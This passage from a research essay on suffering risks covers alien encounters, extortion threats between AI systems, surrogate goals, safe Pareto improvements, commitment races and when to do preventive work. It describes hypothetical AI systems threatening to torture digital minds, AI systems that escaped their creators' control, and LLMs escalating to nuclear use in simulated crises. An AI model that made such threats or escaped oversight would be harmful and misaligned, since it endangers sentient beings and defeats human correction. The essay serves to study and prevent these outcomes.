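Much more suffering would depend on an encounter hundreds of millions of years from now, because each side might control a million galaxies by then. The outcome would probably still be undecided, since nothing that happens on Earth can determine the other side's values in advance.

If we met an alien civilisation, threats could cause more suffering than war. Two civilisations can fight over only the galaxies near their border, but if one cares about suffering, the other can threaten to create minds in agony throughout its own territory unless it gets its way. Some writers think human involvement could make a conflict worse for this reason. Riché (2025), in *Longtermist implications of aliens Space-Faring Civilizations*, lists the argument that our civilisation may cause more suffering than others because we are sentient and an enemy may target what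 we value. An enemy could also threaten an AI that wanted only to make paperclips, but the threats would be against paperclips.

A meeting could also reduce suffering. If our descendants found a much weaker civilisation with miserable inhabitants, they could easily help them. Rescuing the inhabitants of an equally powerful civilisation by force would mean war, but our descendants might be able to pay for reforms. Suppose an alien civilisation uses digital workers that suffer, and workers that don't suffer would be 1% less efficient. If the civilisation is indifferent to their suffering, an offer worth slightly more than 1% of its output should be enough to persuade it. Our descendants would need a way to check that the aliens had kept their promise, which would be hard deep inside foreign territory.

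People today would have to influence how such a meeting goes from very far in advance. Suppose we give a civilisation a strong aversion to making threats, and it has a 1% chance of losing that aversion every million years. The chance that it still has the aversion after 500 million years is 0.99^500, or about 0.7%. If the meeting happened then, our influence would be nearly worthless.

Our influence could last until such a meeting if AI systems locked it in, as Finnveden and colleagues think they could. But then the time to influence the meeting is when someone fixes the goals of the AI systems that will be involved. If this happens during the AI transition, the prospect of meeting aliens is mainly a reason to care *how* those goals are fixed. If it is left to a later generation, we can at most influence that generation. Writing a plan for the negotiations themselves wouldn't help much in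 either case.

### Would the neighbours be better or worse?

Other civilisations may affect suffering mainly through the territory they would take if we didn't. In comments from 2023 that Riché quotes, MacAskill argued that if aliens will settle the Milky Way anyway, preventing human extinction changes how its resources are used, not whether they are used. Ord replied that we are more likely than not to be alone in the region we can affect, though it is still quite plausible that we aren't.

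Riché's series breaks the issue into two hypotheses. The first is that other spacefaring civilisations will claim most of the resources within our reach if we don't. The second is that they would do about as much good as we would with the same resources. If both are true, whether humanity survives to settle space matters much less, and how well it would behave there matters relatively more.

In *Other civilizations would recover 84% of our cosmic resources*, Riché estimates how far the first hypothesis holds. The best guess, 84%, comes from simulations that Tristan Cook published in 2022. A more conservative estimate, 64%, comes from Finnveden's 2019 work, in which humanity gets about 5% of the region it could reach, and 36% of that share would go to nobody if we didn't exist.

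Both figures are averages over possible universes, weighted by how much our decisions matter in each, so neither is the probability that aliens exist. The weights depend on which decision theory one accepts. Under causal decision theory, only the effects of our actions count. Our choices then matter most in universes where we are alone, because we could claim the most resources there, and Riché finds the first hypothesis mostly false. Evidential decision theory also counts what an action is *evidence* of. In a large enough universe there are exact copies of us, and if we choose something, they choose it too. Universes with more civilisations contain more of these copies, up to the point where most civilisations can see aliens and ours would be an exception. Crowded universes therefore get more weight, which produces the 84%, a figure that people who reject evidential reasoning have no reason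 to use.

The consequences for suffering are easier to see in a formula. Let R be the resources our civilisation would claim, f the fraction that others would otherwise take, and a and b the suffering per unit of resources under our control and theirs. If we expand, total suffering changes by

R × (a − f × b)

If we are alone, f is zero and expanding can only add suffering, unless our settlers relieve existing suffering in nature. If f is 0.84 and the aliens are as bad as we are, our expansion increases total suffering by only 16% of what we would cause. If they are twice as bad, expanding reduces the total, because 1 − 1.68 is negative. But for a given R, cutting a by a tenth prevents the same amount of suffering whatever f and b are. So the existence of aliens could change whether someone worried about s-risks should welcome human expansion, but it doesn't weaken the case for making our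 civilisation less cruel.

There is little evidence about b, because humans are our only example of a species that might settle space. In another passage that Riché quotes, Tomasik thinks humans are plausibly more compassionate than a random alien species would be, partly because we are unusually compassionate among animals. But minds that humans designed might suffer in ways more like our own, so we might count more of their experiences as suffering. DiGiovanni points out that people have gradually extended moral concern to strangers and some animals, but have also created factory farming and committed genocide, and are unusually prone to planned aggression for a primate.

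In *The convergent path to the stars*, Riché gives a reason to expect alien civilisations to resemble ours. A spacefaring civilisation has to win a long series of contests between biochemistries, planets, species, regions, political systems and companies. Each contest removes some possibilities, so the beings who finally shape such civilisations may be more alike than people assume. For example, a winning species would probably be social and able to accumulate culture.

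This argument gives more reason to expect aliens to share our abilities than our attitudes to suffering, because species that cooperate well within a group can still be cruel to outsiders. Riché also suggests that as few as ten people could shape our own spacefaring civilisation. A civilisation's behaviour could then depend heavily on who those people were. Even if humans and aliens were equally cruel on average, individual civilisations could therefore differ enormously, and it would still matter a great deal who ended up in charge of ours.

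### Aliens that nobody ever meets

Aliens could affect how much suffering there is even if we never detect any. Tomasik imagines settlers running simulations of alien evolution. These would also be useful to a mature AI system that expected to meet others and wanted to predict how they would bargain.

A very large number of simulated beings could suffer. If there are several hard steps, almost every simulated planet would have animals or microbes but no civilisation. If one planet in a million with animals produces a species that builds spacecraft, an AI that ran evolution from the beginning would have to simulate about a million worlds of animals to get one civilisation to study. Those animals would go hungry and be hunted. The AI would also need many civilisations to learn how much they vary. It might save computing power by starting each simulation shortly before the species reached space,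 but the simulation would still include wars, diseases and perhaps factory farms.

An AI could run these simulations even if the observable universe contains no aliens, which is the bleakest possibility Sandberg and colleagues raise, as long as the AI doubted that this was true. It could also start soon after the AI transition, long before any probe reached another galaxy. On the other hand, an AI that understood its neighbours might avoid a war that would cause far more suffering than the simulations did. The best solution would be to get the same information from models too simple to feel anything, but nobody yet knows how simple they would have to be.

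*AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* (Bostrom, 2024) gives another reason why AI systems might think hard about distant beings. The "cosmic host" is the being or group of beings whose preferences dominate at the largest scale. It could be galactic civilisations, superintelligent AI systems, the creators of a simulation we live in, or gods. Bostrom thinks a host probably exists, mainly because the universe may be infinite, there may be many universes, or we may be in a simulation.

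The host could influence places it can't reach. For example, a distant civilisation might predict how an AI here would behave and, if the prediction is favourable, give better treatment to something the AI cares about. An AI that understood this would have a reason to behave well even if it and the civilisation never exchanged a message. Many civilisations reasoning like this might settle on shared norms. Bostrom concludes that we have moral and practical reasons to build AI systems that would be good cosmic citizens, meaning they would respect such norms and cooperate with others instead of insisting on human preferences no matter what.

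That conclusion depends on five assumptions. Advanced civilisations must be rational in roughly the sense we understand, able to coordinate without contact, and interested in places they don't control. Their preferences must also give us a reason to comply, and an AI must be able to work out what those preferences are. If each assumption had a 70% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance of all five would be about 17%. Some may be less likely than that. Evolution on Earth has produced clever animals, such as octopuses, that show no sign of interest in distant strangers. Advanced civilisations might also disagree with each other, or not care. If the strongest civilisation imposes a rule on everyone else, obeying it may be prudent, but it is hard to see why it would be a moral duty.

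A further difficulty for s-risks is that cosmic norms might not forbid suffering. Bostrom allows that they might reflect the preferences of whoever has the most power. He also describes a case in which the host would prefer us to fail at giving AI our values. If most of its members were AI systems that had escaped their creators' control, and such systems usually ended up with the same goal, they might welcome another AI like them. An AI that deferred to such a host could abandon its designers' commitment to preventing suffering. It would be safer to build an AI that is willing to cooperate with strangers but won't create suffering minds to please them.

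### What to give the AI systems that would do the meeting

AI systems will almost certainly handle any encounter with aliens far from Earth, since they can survive the journey and wait for millions of years. Their dispositions therefore matter more than any instructions about what to say. Some dispositions would be useful whatever the aliens were like, such as refusing to run detailed simulations of beings that might suffer. Developers could start building this refusal into AI systems during the AI transition, but its reliability would depend on how well they understood which computations involve suffering.

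Another helpful trait is being easy to satisfy. Bostrom observes that humans would much rather have one galaxy for certain than a 1% chance of a hundred. An agent with such preferences has little reason to gamble on a war, so others have less reason to fear it. Two agents that each wanted as many galaxies as possible would find it harder to agree on a border, though they might still prefer a compromise to the losses from fighting.

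In case developers fail to give an AI good goals, Riché suggests training early systems to actively want *not* to settle space. The developers could remove this aversion later, once they had shown that the AI accepted correction. This might appeal to someone worried about s-risks because it would keep a badly designed AI away from most of the resources it could misuse and most of the neighbours it could threaten. But the aversion would have to survive in a system whose other goals had already gone wrong, and it would help less if the neighbours took the space instead. If others would claim 84% of the space the AI would have settled and were equally cruel, keeping the AI at home would prevent only 16% of the suffering it would have caused there.

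## Would bargaining or conflict among mature AI systems be the decisive moment?

AI systems may face powerful rivals long before they meet aliens. Several companies and countries are developing advanced AI, and if none of them pulls far ahead, their mature systems will have to share the solar system. A dispute between those systems could determine how much suffering there is. Threats are a greater worry than battles, as they are in a meeting with aliens. For example, an AI could threaten to torture digital minds unless a rival that cares about suffering hands over its factories.

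Both sides lose when someone carries out a threat like this. The threatener uses up energy and computing power without getting the factories, and the target fails to prevent what it most wanted to prevent. Neither has to want suffering for its own sake. In *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, Baumann counts such threats among the important forms of agential s-risk. How dangerous they are depends on how often bargaining would fail between parties intelligent enough to see that a deal would benefit both.

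### Why rational parties fight

Suppose two AI systems, Red and Blue, both want a region of space worth 100 units. Each has an even chance of winning a war, and each would lose 10 units in the fighting, whoever won. War is then worth 50 − 10 = 40 units to each on average, so both would prefer any split that gave each of them more than 40. In 1995, the political scientist James Fearon gave three reasons why rational leaders might still pass up such a deal: private information, an inability to make binding promises, and stakes that the parties can't divide. Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni (2022) build on this list in *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?*, a series of essays about conflict between AI systems.

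Private information can make war a reasonable gamble. Suppose Red doesn't know how strong Blue is. If Blue is strong, Red has the same even chance of winning as before, but if Blue is weak, Red would win 80% of the time. A strong Blue will accept at least 40 units, and a weak Blue at least 10. Red can offer 40 and keep 60 for certain. Or it can offer 10, in which case it keeps 90 if Blue is weak, but if Blue is strong there is a war, which is worth 40 to Red. If Blue is equally likely to be weak or strong, the low offer is worth 65 on average, so Red makes it, and half the time there is a war. Blue can't prevent this by announcing that it is strong, because it would say the same if it were weak, and proving its strength might expose secrets that Red could exploit.

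An inability to commit can cause war even without uncertainty. Suppose Red has an even chance of winning today but will have only a 20% chance next year, because Blue is growing faster. If Red fights now, it expects 40 units. If it waits, Blue will be able to push it down to about 10. Blue would promise Red 45 units permanently, but it would have no reason to keep that promise once it was stronger, so Red attacks. Rapid AI progress could make such shifts in power larger and more frequent than those between countries.

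In *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, Clifton illustrates indivisible stakes with a holy site that two countries claim. The countries could draw lots instead of fighting, but the loser would have no reason to accept the result unless something forced it to. Indivisible stakes are therefore mostly a problem for parties who can't commit.

### What inspection and binding promises would solve

Mature AI systems might be able to remove all three of Fearon's causes. Clifton suggests they could copy themselves and let a rival examine the copies. If a system had a weakness to hide, its copies and the rival's could examine each other in isolation and report only what the parties needed to make a deal. To make a promise binding, Red and Blue could jointly build a successor whose goal was to carry out their treaty. This "value handshake" would let Blue guarantee Red its 45 units, and a similar arrangement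 could bind both to the result of a lottery.

Clifton gives several reasons why AI systems might still fail to do this. Early systems may be able to start a destructive conflict before they can design successors or understand a rival's inner workings. They may also be reluctant to spend time making themselves transparent while rivals advance. Some civilisations may be so complex that others could find out how willing they are to fight only by running resource-intensive simulations of them. Of these obstacles, only complexity would clearly still affect mature systems.

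But Clifton also describes a cause of war, miscoordination, that inspection and binding promises don't remove. Red and Blue may know that dozens of peaceful deals are available and still not settle on the same one. The Center on Long-Term Risk gives an example in a research agenda from April 2026. Two AI systems can each build a successor that will always demand 60% of some resource, and neither can immediately check what the other has built. Each builds one hoping the other will settle for 40%, and they discover too late that their demands add up to 120%.

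Each side may prefer not to let its successor back down, even if the successor finds that its rival has made the same demand, because a rival that expected it to back down would have a strong reason to demand more.

The ability to make binding commitments can therefore cause conflict as well as prevent it. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining*, AI systems that could read each other's code could verify each other's cooperative commitments, but they might also find aggressive commitments more attractive because rivals would believe them. Clifton warns that a partial improvement in credibility could make matters worse, because parties may commit to carrying out threats more often when their threats are more credible.

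The values of the AI systems matter too. If Red and Blue each counted a unit lost by the other as worth half a unit gained by itself, the range of deals that both prefer to war would shrink from 40 to 60 units for Red to about 47 to 53. A smaller range makes every other cause of conflict more dangerous. Clifton thinks AI systems could acquire this kind of spite in training if developers select those that do best relative to their opponents, because harming an opponent then improves a system's rank as much as doing better itself.

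### A small threat game

Suppose an AI that cares about suffering owns a factory worth 10 units. Another AI wants the factory and can threaten to create suffering that the owner would give up 100 units to prevent. The threatener would lose 2 units by carrying out the threat. The table shows what each side gains or loses compared with a world where nobody makes a threat.

| What happens | Threatener | Target | Is there suffering? |
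|---|---|---|---|
| Neither side can commit | 0 | 0 | No |
| The threatener commits first | +10 | −10 | No |
| The target commits first | 0 | 0 | No |
| Both commit before seeing what the other has done | −2 | −100 | Yes |
| Both commit, but the target already has a surrogate goal | −2 | 0 | No |

If neither side can commit, the threat isn't credible, because once the target has refused, the threatener would lose 2 units by carrying it out and gain nothing. If the threatener commits first, the target has to choose between losing 10 units and losing 100, so it hands over the factory. If the target commits first to refusing all such demands, the threatener can see that it would only lose 2 units by making and carrying out a threat, so it leaves the target alone. Each side therefore wants to commit first. If both commit, each thinking it is first, the threatener carries out the threat and the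 target loses 100 units.

Both can be rational and still end up there. Suppose the threatener thinks there is a chance p that the target has already committed to refuse. The expected gain from committing to the threat is

10 × (1 − p) − 2 × p = 10 − 12p

which is positive unless p is above about 83%. The target expects to lose 10 if it does nothing. If it commits to refuse, it loses nothing as long as the threatener finds out in time, and 100 otherwise. It should therefore commit if it is more than 90% sure that the threatener will find out in time. A target that is 95% sure will make the commitment and accept a 1 in 20 chance of catastrophe.

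A target that cared ten times as much about the suffering would have to be 99% sure. Greater compassion would make the target more likely to give in, and so a more attractive one to threaten.

The last row of the table depends on the idea of a surrogate goal, a harmless aim that an agent adopts so that others threaten that aim instead of what the agent really cares about. Caspar Oesterheld, a researcher on cooperation between AI systems, proposed the idea in 2016. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Baumann coined the term in 2017. Baumann's example of such a goal is preventing the existence of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 centimetres across.

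Suppose the target of a threat hands its negotiations over to an AI that dislikes a certain kind of platinum sphere as much as the threatened suffering. The threatener can now threaten to make the sphere instead. If that takes slightly fewer resources than creating the suffering and works equally well as a threat, the threatener will prefer it. When bargaining fails, the threatener then makes a platinum sphere instead of causing suffering.

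The target may still lose its factory, since its negotiator gives in as often as before. Baumann thinks a surrogate goal should leave threats as profitable as they were. Making them more profitable would encourage extortion, while making them less profitable would give threateners a reason to punish anyone who adopted a surrogate goal, and they would direct the punishment at the original goal.

Surrogate goals have to meet several other conditions. The threatener must believe in the new goal before committing to a threat against the old one, but once the target really dislikes platinum spheres, it has a reason to keep that secret. Baumann suggests announcing the change before making it, or building the goal into an AI from the start. The sphere must also continue to cost about as much to make as the suffering, which could change if platinum became cheap. Baumann's later essay *Challenges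 to implementing surrogate goals* adds the problem of private information, since neither side may know exactly how attractive the different threats are to the other.

The order of the target's own decisions also matters. If it expects to adopt a surrogate goal later, it can commit now to refusing all demands, knowing that a failed negotiation will produce nothing worse than a sphere. A threatener that saw this would have good reason to make the original threat instead. The Center on Long-Term Risk therefore thinks surrogate goals may work only if an agent adopts them before making any other bargaining commitments.

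### Safe Pareto improvements

Surrogate goals are one example of a safe Pareto improvement. A Pareto improvement leaves nobody worse off and at least one party better off. It is safe if this is true no matter how the parties would otherwise have bargained, so they don't have to agree on what is fair or how likely they are to fight.

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) introduces the idea with an example in which two countries both want an oil-rich desert. Each has a commission that decides what to do. If both send armies to seize the desert, they go to war and each gets −5. If one sends an army to seize it and the other only defends its own borders, the first gets 2 and the second gets 0. If both only defend their borders, each gets 1.

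The parliaments could agree to forbid their commissions from raising armies but let each claim the desert by sending its country's leader there. If both leaders turn up, the commissions must treat this as being as bad as war, although it is really worth 1 to each country. The commissions then face the same numbers as before, so they should make the same choices. Whenever they would have gone to war, the two leaders meet in the desert instead, and each country gets 1 instead of −5. The parliaments can agree to this without estimating how often the commissions would have gone to war.

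This argument assumes that the commissions never choose an option that is worse for them whatever the other side does, and that they play games with the same structure in the same way. It also assumes that the instructions are public and binding, and that each country's instructions apply only if the other gives matching ones. Otherwise one country could keep its army and invade its unarmed neighbour. In the longer journal version, Oesterheld and Conitzer also describe improvements that need only one party to give its representative new goals.

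A change that would benefit everyone if they all adopted it may still not appeal to each party beforehand. Someone might worry that if they agree to make failed bargaining less harmful, the other side will bargain harder. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) addresses this worry for computer programs that can read each other's code. In its example, two AI assistants are arranging a meeting between two people. One time slot is worth 3 to the first person and 1 to the second, another is worth 1 to the first and 3 to the second, and a third is worth 1 to each. If the assistants insist on different slots, there is no meeting and both people get 0.

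DiGiovanni and colleagues propose programs that first bargain as they normally would. If their demands clash, the programs compare lists of fallback outcomes that each would accept, and choose one that appears on both. Under certain assumptions, each player will want to accept fallbacks that guarantee both sides at least their worst payoff from any efficient outcome, meaning one where neither side could do better without the other doing worse. In the example, that payoff is 1 for each side. Such a fallback gives the other side no more than it would have got by giving in completely, so it doesn't reward refusing to compromise.

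In the threat game, the efficient outcomes are that the target keeps the factory or hands it over. Across these outcomes, the threatener's worst payoff is 0 and the target's is −10. If their commitments clash, they could get exactly these payoffs by destroying the factory. This is wasteful, but the target loses 10 instead of 100, the threatener loses nothing instead of 2, and nobody suffers.

The result assumes that the players choose their programs independently, that each can check what the other's program would have done in other circumstances, and that nobody expects others to punish willingness to renegotiate. The Center on Long-Term Risk is trying to relax these assumptions. It also reports that the published method offers its fallback too freely, which invites exploitation, though this looks fixable. Some improvements may not require anyone to read code. *Promises Made, Promises Kept*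 (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) studies promises that others can check by watching what happens, such as a promise not to use a certain weapon.

Safe Pareto improvements make conflict less harmful but don't always end it. The Center describes two AI systems bargaining over the values of a successor, where one system will set off a doomsday device if it doesn't get 80% of the influence. If bargaining fails, their fallback is for both to attempt a takeover without doomsday devices. Another proposal is to simulate a war and accept the result, but this would prevent little suffering if the simulated soldiers were detailed enough to feel pain.

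### How current AI systems handle threats

Experiments on language models give some idea of how AI systems bargain today. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), by Payne, put GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash in charge of opposing sides in a simulated nuclear crisis. The simulations ran to more than 300 turns in total, according to a later paper, *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026). Threats led to counter-escalation more often than to compliance. No model accommodated its opponent or withdrew, even under acute pressure, though models sometimes reduced the level of violence. All of them readily crossed the nuclear threshold, but full-scale strategic attacks were rare.

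The most relevant finding is that conflict escalated faster when both sides were highly credible, as Clifton's warning about credibility would lead us to expect. But these models could not examine each other's code or build a successor to enforce a treaty. They were also playing human leaders in English, so they may have been imitating what they had read about the Cold War. Much more capable models have come out since.

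*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models could adopt a surrogate goal. The researchers wrote 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat and an equally costly threat to burn money. For example, a competitor might threaten to spend $100 on adverts attacking the user's business, or to burn $100. A model with the right surrogate goal should give in to both equally often.

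They compared four methods. The simplest was to explain surrogate goals in the model's instructions, and another was to fine-tune the model by training it further on examples. The other two split the task into three steps. The model first checks whether someone is threatening to burn money. If so, it rewrites the scenario in a fresh session, replacing that threat with an ordinary one. Then, in another session with no mention of surrogate goals, it chooses whether to give in. This last session is separate because the model might be less likely to give in if its context showed that the original threat was harmless. One of these two methods used a model specially trained to do the rewriting.

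Fine-tuning and a three-step method worked about equally well, and both worked far better than instructions alone. The three-step method had the fewest side effects. The other methods made some models behave worse in situations unrelated to surrogate threats.

This shows that developers can get a language model, even an old one, to respond roughly correctly to surrogate threats, since all the fine-tuning used GPT-3.5. But the experiment tested only the target's responses, not whether a threatener would believe in the surrogate goal and switch to threatening it. A surrogate goal can't prevent any suffering unless both happen.

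There is less evidence about whether models would think of such solutions themselves. In April 2026, the Center on Long-Term Risk reported its informal impression that current models were mostly poor at reasoning about safe Pareto improvements, even with plenty of background material. It added that the range of tasks models can help with might soon grow quickly. *Evals for "SPI-incompatible" behavior and reasoning* (DiGiovanni, 2026) describes how to test models for commitments and mistakes that would rule out these improvements later.

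None of these experiments is strong evidence about mature systems, which would have far more knowledge and much better ways to make commitments. The experiments are better evidence about early systems, whose habits could matter if later systems inherit them.

### When would the outcome be decided?

Perhaps mature AI systems will solve bargaining without any help. They would have enormous resources to lose and could study the problem far more thoroughly than we can. Safe Pareto improvements are good for everyone who adopts them, and the Center itself expects AI systems to use them by default. Simpler methods can also limit the damage from disagreements about fairness. Eliezer Yudkowsky, for example, has proposed accepting unfair demands just rarely enough that the other side gains nothing by making them. Suppose Red thinks that 5 units out of 10 would be fair, and Blue demands 6. If Red accepts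 with a probability slightly below five in six, Blue expects slightly less than 5 units and would have done better to ask for 5. If Blue demands 6 anyway because it sincerely thinks 6 is fair, they still reach a deal more than 80% of the time.

That policy deters Blue only if Blue learns of it before committing to a demand. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, an online post from April 2025, initially argued that a superintelligent AI could resist pressure from its rivals by committing before it simulated them. Within days, its author reported a potentially fatal flaw, but still thought the proposed solution might stop a small clash of commitments from becoming a disaster.

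More worryingly, AI systems might make commitments long before they are mature. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, argues that agents who care only about consequences will give in to credible threats, and will make threats when they expect them to work. Whoever commits first can therefore control what the others do. Everybody would be better off if they all thought carefully before committing, but each gains by committing sooner. The race could begin before the rivals meet, because an AI might commit after merely imagining what others could demand.

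In Kokotajlo's example, two AI systems each resolve to punish bullies but define bullying slightly differently. One judges fairness by the Nash bargaining solution and the other by the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. Many years later they meet and go to war. The disagreement could be quite small. Suppose two such systems, Red and Blue, are dividing 100 units of energy. Red's benefit is proportional to its share, while Blue needs four times the energy for twice the benefit. The Nash solution maximises the product of their benefits, which gives Red about 67 units. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each side the same fraction of its best possible result, which gives Red about 62. If each had committed to the solution that favoured it, they would fight over about 5 units.

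Kokotajlo argues that even intelligent systems may fail to foresee this, because the pressure to commit early applies before they have had time to become wise about bargaining. The fact that people rarely carry out extreme threats today is also limited reassurance, because an AI might be able to commit itself to seeking revenge forever just by editing its code, while a person can't be sure of sticking to such a decision. Kokotajlo also considers the possibility that an AI foolish enough to rush into commitments would make too many other mistakes to be dangerous, but doesn't want to rely on it. If commitment races do work this way, AI systems in the later conflict would only be carrying out what they decided during the transition.

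If AI systems didn't make such commitments early but kept habits from their early development, the outcome of their bargaining would still be undecided when they matured. They might have a little spite left over from competitive training, or a particular view of what counts as a fair demand. Greater intelligence wouldn't necessarily correct these habits, because an AI would use its existing values and ways of reasoning to decide whether to change them. The Center makes a similar point about attitudes to decision theory, the study of how rational agents should choose.

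Ordinary safety rules could have lasting effects too. The Center imagines developers who forbid an AI to change its values without human approval. This is a sensible precaution, but if a war between AI systems killed all the humans, the surviving AI could never adopt a surrogate goal. The developers could avoid this by letting the AI adopt a surrogate goal if no humans are left to approve one.

Small differences in bargaining habits could add up over many negotiations. If mature systems had ten major disputes, each with a 5% chance of ending in carried-out threats, the chance of this happening at least once would be about 40%, compared with about 10% if the chance per dispute were 1%. Improving the early systems' habits would therefore prevent a great deal of expected suffering, even though no dispute's outcome would be settled in advance. Clifton describes the aim as getting early AI systems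 into a "basin of attraction of good bargaining", from which further thought would lead them towards better methods rather than catastrophic commitments.

The likelihood of each possibility is hard to estimate. Mature systems seem most likely to avoid failures caused by private information or weak promises, because those problems shrink as technology improves. They seem less likely to avoid incompatible commitments, which can be made before the technology to prevent them exists. Suppose there is a 60% chance that mature systems solve bargaining whatever we do, a 25% chance that early commitments decide the outcome, and a 15% chance that the outcome stays open but depends on inherited habits. Work on bargaining could then help in the last two cases, which total 40%, but only if it influenced AI systems before they made their commitments or formed their habits.

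A great deal of suffering could therefore depend on this moment, but people today can affect it mainly through the AI transition. Much of the useful work is specific to bargaining, and making AI obey its developers would not accomplish it, because an obedient AI could still make a disastrous commitment on their behalf. Some precautions would take little effort, such as not training AI systems to value a rival's losses and not letting them make irrevocable commitments before they have considered safer alternatives. Developers would have to apply the second precaution carefully, because a rule that delayed *every* commitment could keep an AI from adopting a surrogate goal before a rival made its threat.

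## Would those who face the later moments need help from today?

Mature AI systems may solve bargaining without our help, and those who face every later moment could similarly manage without it. Even when a decision affects trillions of beings, whoever makes it can do so well without us if they care about suffering and know how to prevent it. Our successors should know far more than we do, and they may have superintelligent AI to advise them.

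### What can wait for better help

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) reply to the view that we should leave almost everything to superintelligence and work now only on alignment, which means getting AI systems to pursue the goals their designers intend. The argument is that if alignment fails, AI takes over and no other preparation matters, and if it succeeds, aligned AI can deal with the rest.

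MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that some problems can wait. If AI will soon discover drugs much faster than people can, a chemist who searches by hand today helps only the patients who fall ill before then. They also see limited value in preparing for nanotechnology, or for technology that reshapes people's preferences, because both will probably arrive late. But they think a problem needs work now if it arises before AI can help with it, or if some opportunities to deal with it disappear before then.

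A seizure of power could happen too early for superintelligence to help. A group might use moderately capable AI to take over a country. The group would control the superintelligence when it arrived, so nobody else could use it to restore the balance of power.

Opportunities can disappear because early rules set precedents, or because a treaty takes years to negotiate however clever the negotiators' advisers are. They can also disappear once people know who has won. Suppose the United States has an 80% chance of winning the race to superintelligence and China has a 20% chance, and that the benefit to each country rises with the square root of its share of the world's resources. For China, a guaranteed 20% of resources is worth 0.45, while a 20% chance of getting everything is worth only 0.2. For the United States, a guaranteed 80% is worth 0.89, while an 80% chance of everything is worth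 0.8. Both should therefore agree in advance to share. After the race, sharing would reduce the winner's benefit from 1 to 0.89 or less, so the winner would have no reason to sign.

The same reasoning could apply to a ban on torturing digital minds to extort concessions. Governments might find it easiest to agree on one while none knows who will be able to make such threats and who will be the target.

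Better knowledge is also less useful to people who have no time to apply it. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to compress a century of technological progress into less than a decade. If the 20th century had run ten times as fast, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the negotiations, thought even a 24-hour limit would have led to a much riskier decision.

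Some of the later moments need more help from today than others. MacAskill and Moorhouse list space governance and digital minds among the challenges where opportunities may close early. Bargaining between AI systems also needs early work if those systems could make commitments before they are wise enough to avoid bad ones. A meeting with aliens hundreds of millions of years from now mostly doesn't need early work, because our descendants would have plenty of time to prepare, unless the AI transition has already fixed the goals of the systems involved.

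### Whether to work early or late

Even when a problem needs some early work, most of the work might be better left until later. Ord (2014), in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, compares people thinking about distant risks to nearsighted people. Someone might spend a decade on one approach to AI safety, then learn that another risk was more serious or that mainstream researchers would have done the same work anyway. Ord thinks specialised research done decades early could easily have less than a tenth of the value it would have later.

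Other kinds of work are more valuable if they come early. A movement heading in the wrong direction should find out as soon as possible, and training is useful for longer if people get it at the start of their careers. An hour spent recruiting others could produce a hundred hours of work later. Some research also has to be done in sequence, so it must start well before the results are needed. Ord is least sure about this last reason, because examples from business suggest a lead time of only a couple of years.

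Ord therefore advised building up people, money and influence first and doing most of the direct work later. He made exceptions for early research that shows whether a risk is credible or persuades academics to take it seriously. In 2014, the median expert in one survey gave even odds of human-level AI by 2040, which left a long time to build up those resources. Far less time remains now, so the same reasoning favours direct work on AI but still favours general preparation for anything centuries away. Ord has since argued in *Broad Timelines* that nobody knows when AI will transform the world, and that people should spread their efforts across early and late dates.

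Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, gives a reason to favour risks that might come soon. Many people will have a chance to work on late risks, but only people alive now can work on early ones. If nobody knows how hard a problem is, Cotton-Barratt suggests, the chance of solving it rises roughly with the logarithm of the work done. An extra hour then adds half as much when the total is twice as large. This gives

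value of work on the early problem / value of work on the late problem = (p₁ / p₂) × (n₁ / n₂) × (r₂ / r₁)

where p is the probability of facing each problem, n is the relevance of today's work to it, and r is all the work that people will do on it before they need a solution.

Cotton-Barratt applied this to compare AI arriving within 20 years with AI arriving in the 50 years after that. Colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute supplied estimates. Their median answers gave 0.22 × 1.5 × 10, or about 3.3, which made preparing for early AI about three times as valuable as preparing for late AI, even though they thought early AI much less likely. A second model, in which work today attracts more work later, made preparing for late AI about one and a half times as valuable. The estimates varied so much that replacing one person's with another's could reverse the result.

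The last term could be enormous for these moments. If people will do a million years of work on rules for interstellar settlement before anyone needs them, but only a thousand on preventing s-risks during the AI transition, that term alone favours the transition by a factor of 1,000. Forethought's research note *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) disputes how far the general argument goes, saying that the usual case for concentrating on early AI leaves out major opposing considerations.

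For s-risks, a further problem with counting on later work is that later people may not do it. A ruler in 2500 might have a trillion AI researchers and assign none of them to preventing suffering. In that case, our own work wouldn't be a tiny addition to a million years of similar work, but there might also be nobody willing to use it.

### Successors who don't care

*The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive* (Brauner and Grosse-Holz, 2018) examines the idea that humanity should survive partly so that wiser descendants can decide whether to settle space. To make a better decision than we would, those descendants would need good values and a good understanding of what settlement would be like. They would also have to act on moral reasons against strong economic incentives, and coordinate well enough that no group set off on its own.

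Descendants who could do all this would probably have settled space fairly humanely anyway. Brauner and Grosse-Holz think most of the expected harm plausibly comes from futures run by indifferent or malicious agents, such as misaligned AI, whom moral concerns would not restrain. Leaving the choice to our successors therefore offers the least protection against these futures.

They illustrate this with invented numbers. For someone who prioritizes preventing suffering, settlement is worth −100 if indifferent agents control it and −10 if good ones do. If the two are equally likely, the expected value is −55. If good agents can choose not to settle, the −10 becomes 0 and the expected value rises to −50, so leaving the decision open removes only 9% of the expected harm.

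The online post *The option value argument doesn't work when it's most needed* collects several versions of this argument. In one, Lukas Gloor, Sotala's co-author, expects most future suffering to come from events that pass a point of no return, not from careful altruists who reach the wrong conclusion. He grants that leaving decisions to later people still has some value, because they might make discoveries that change how we should think about these risks.

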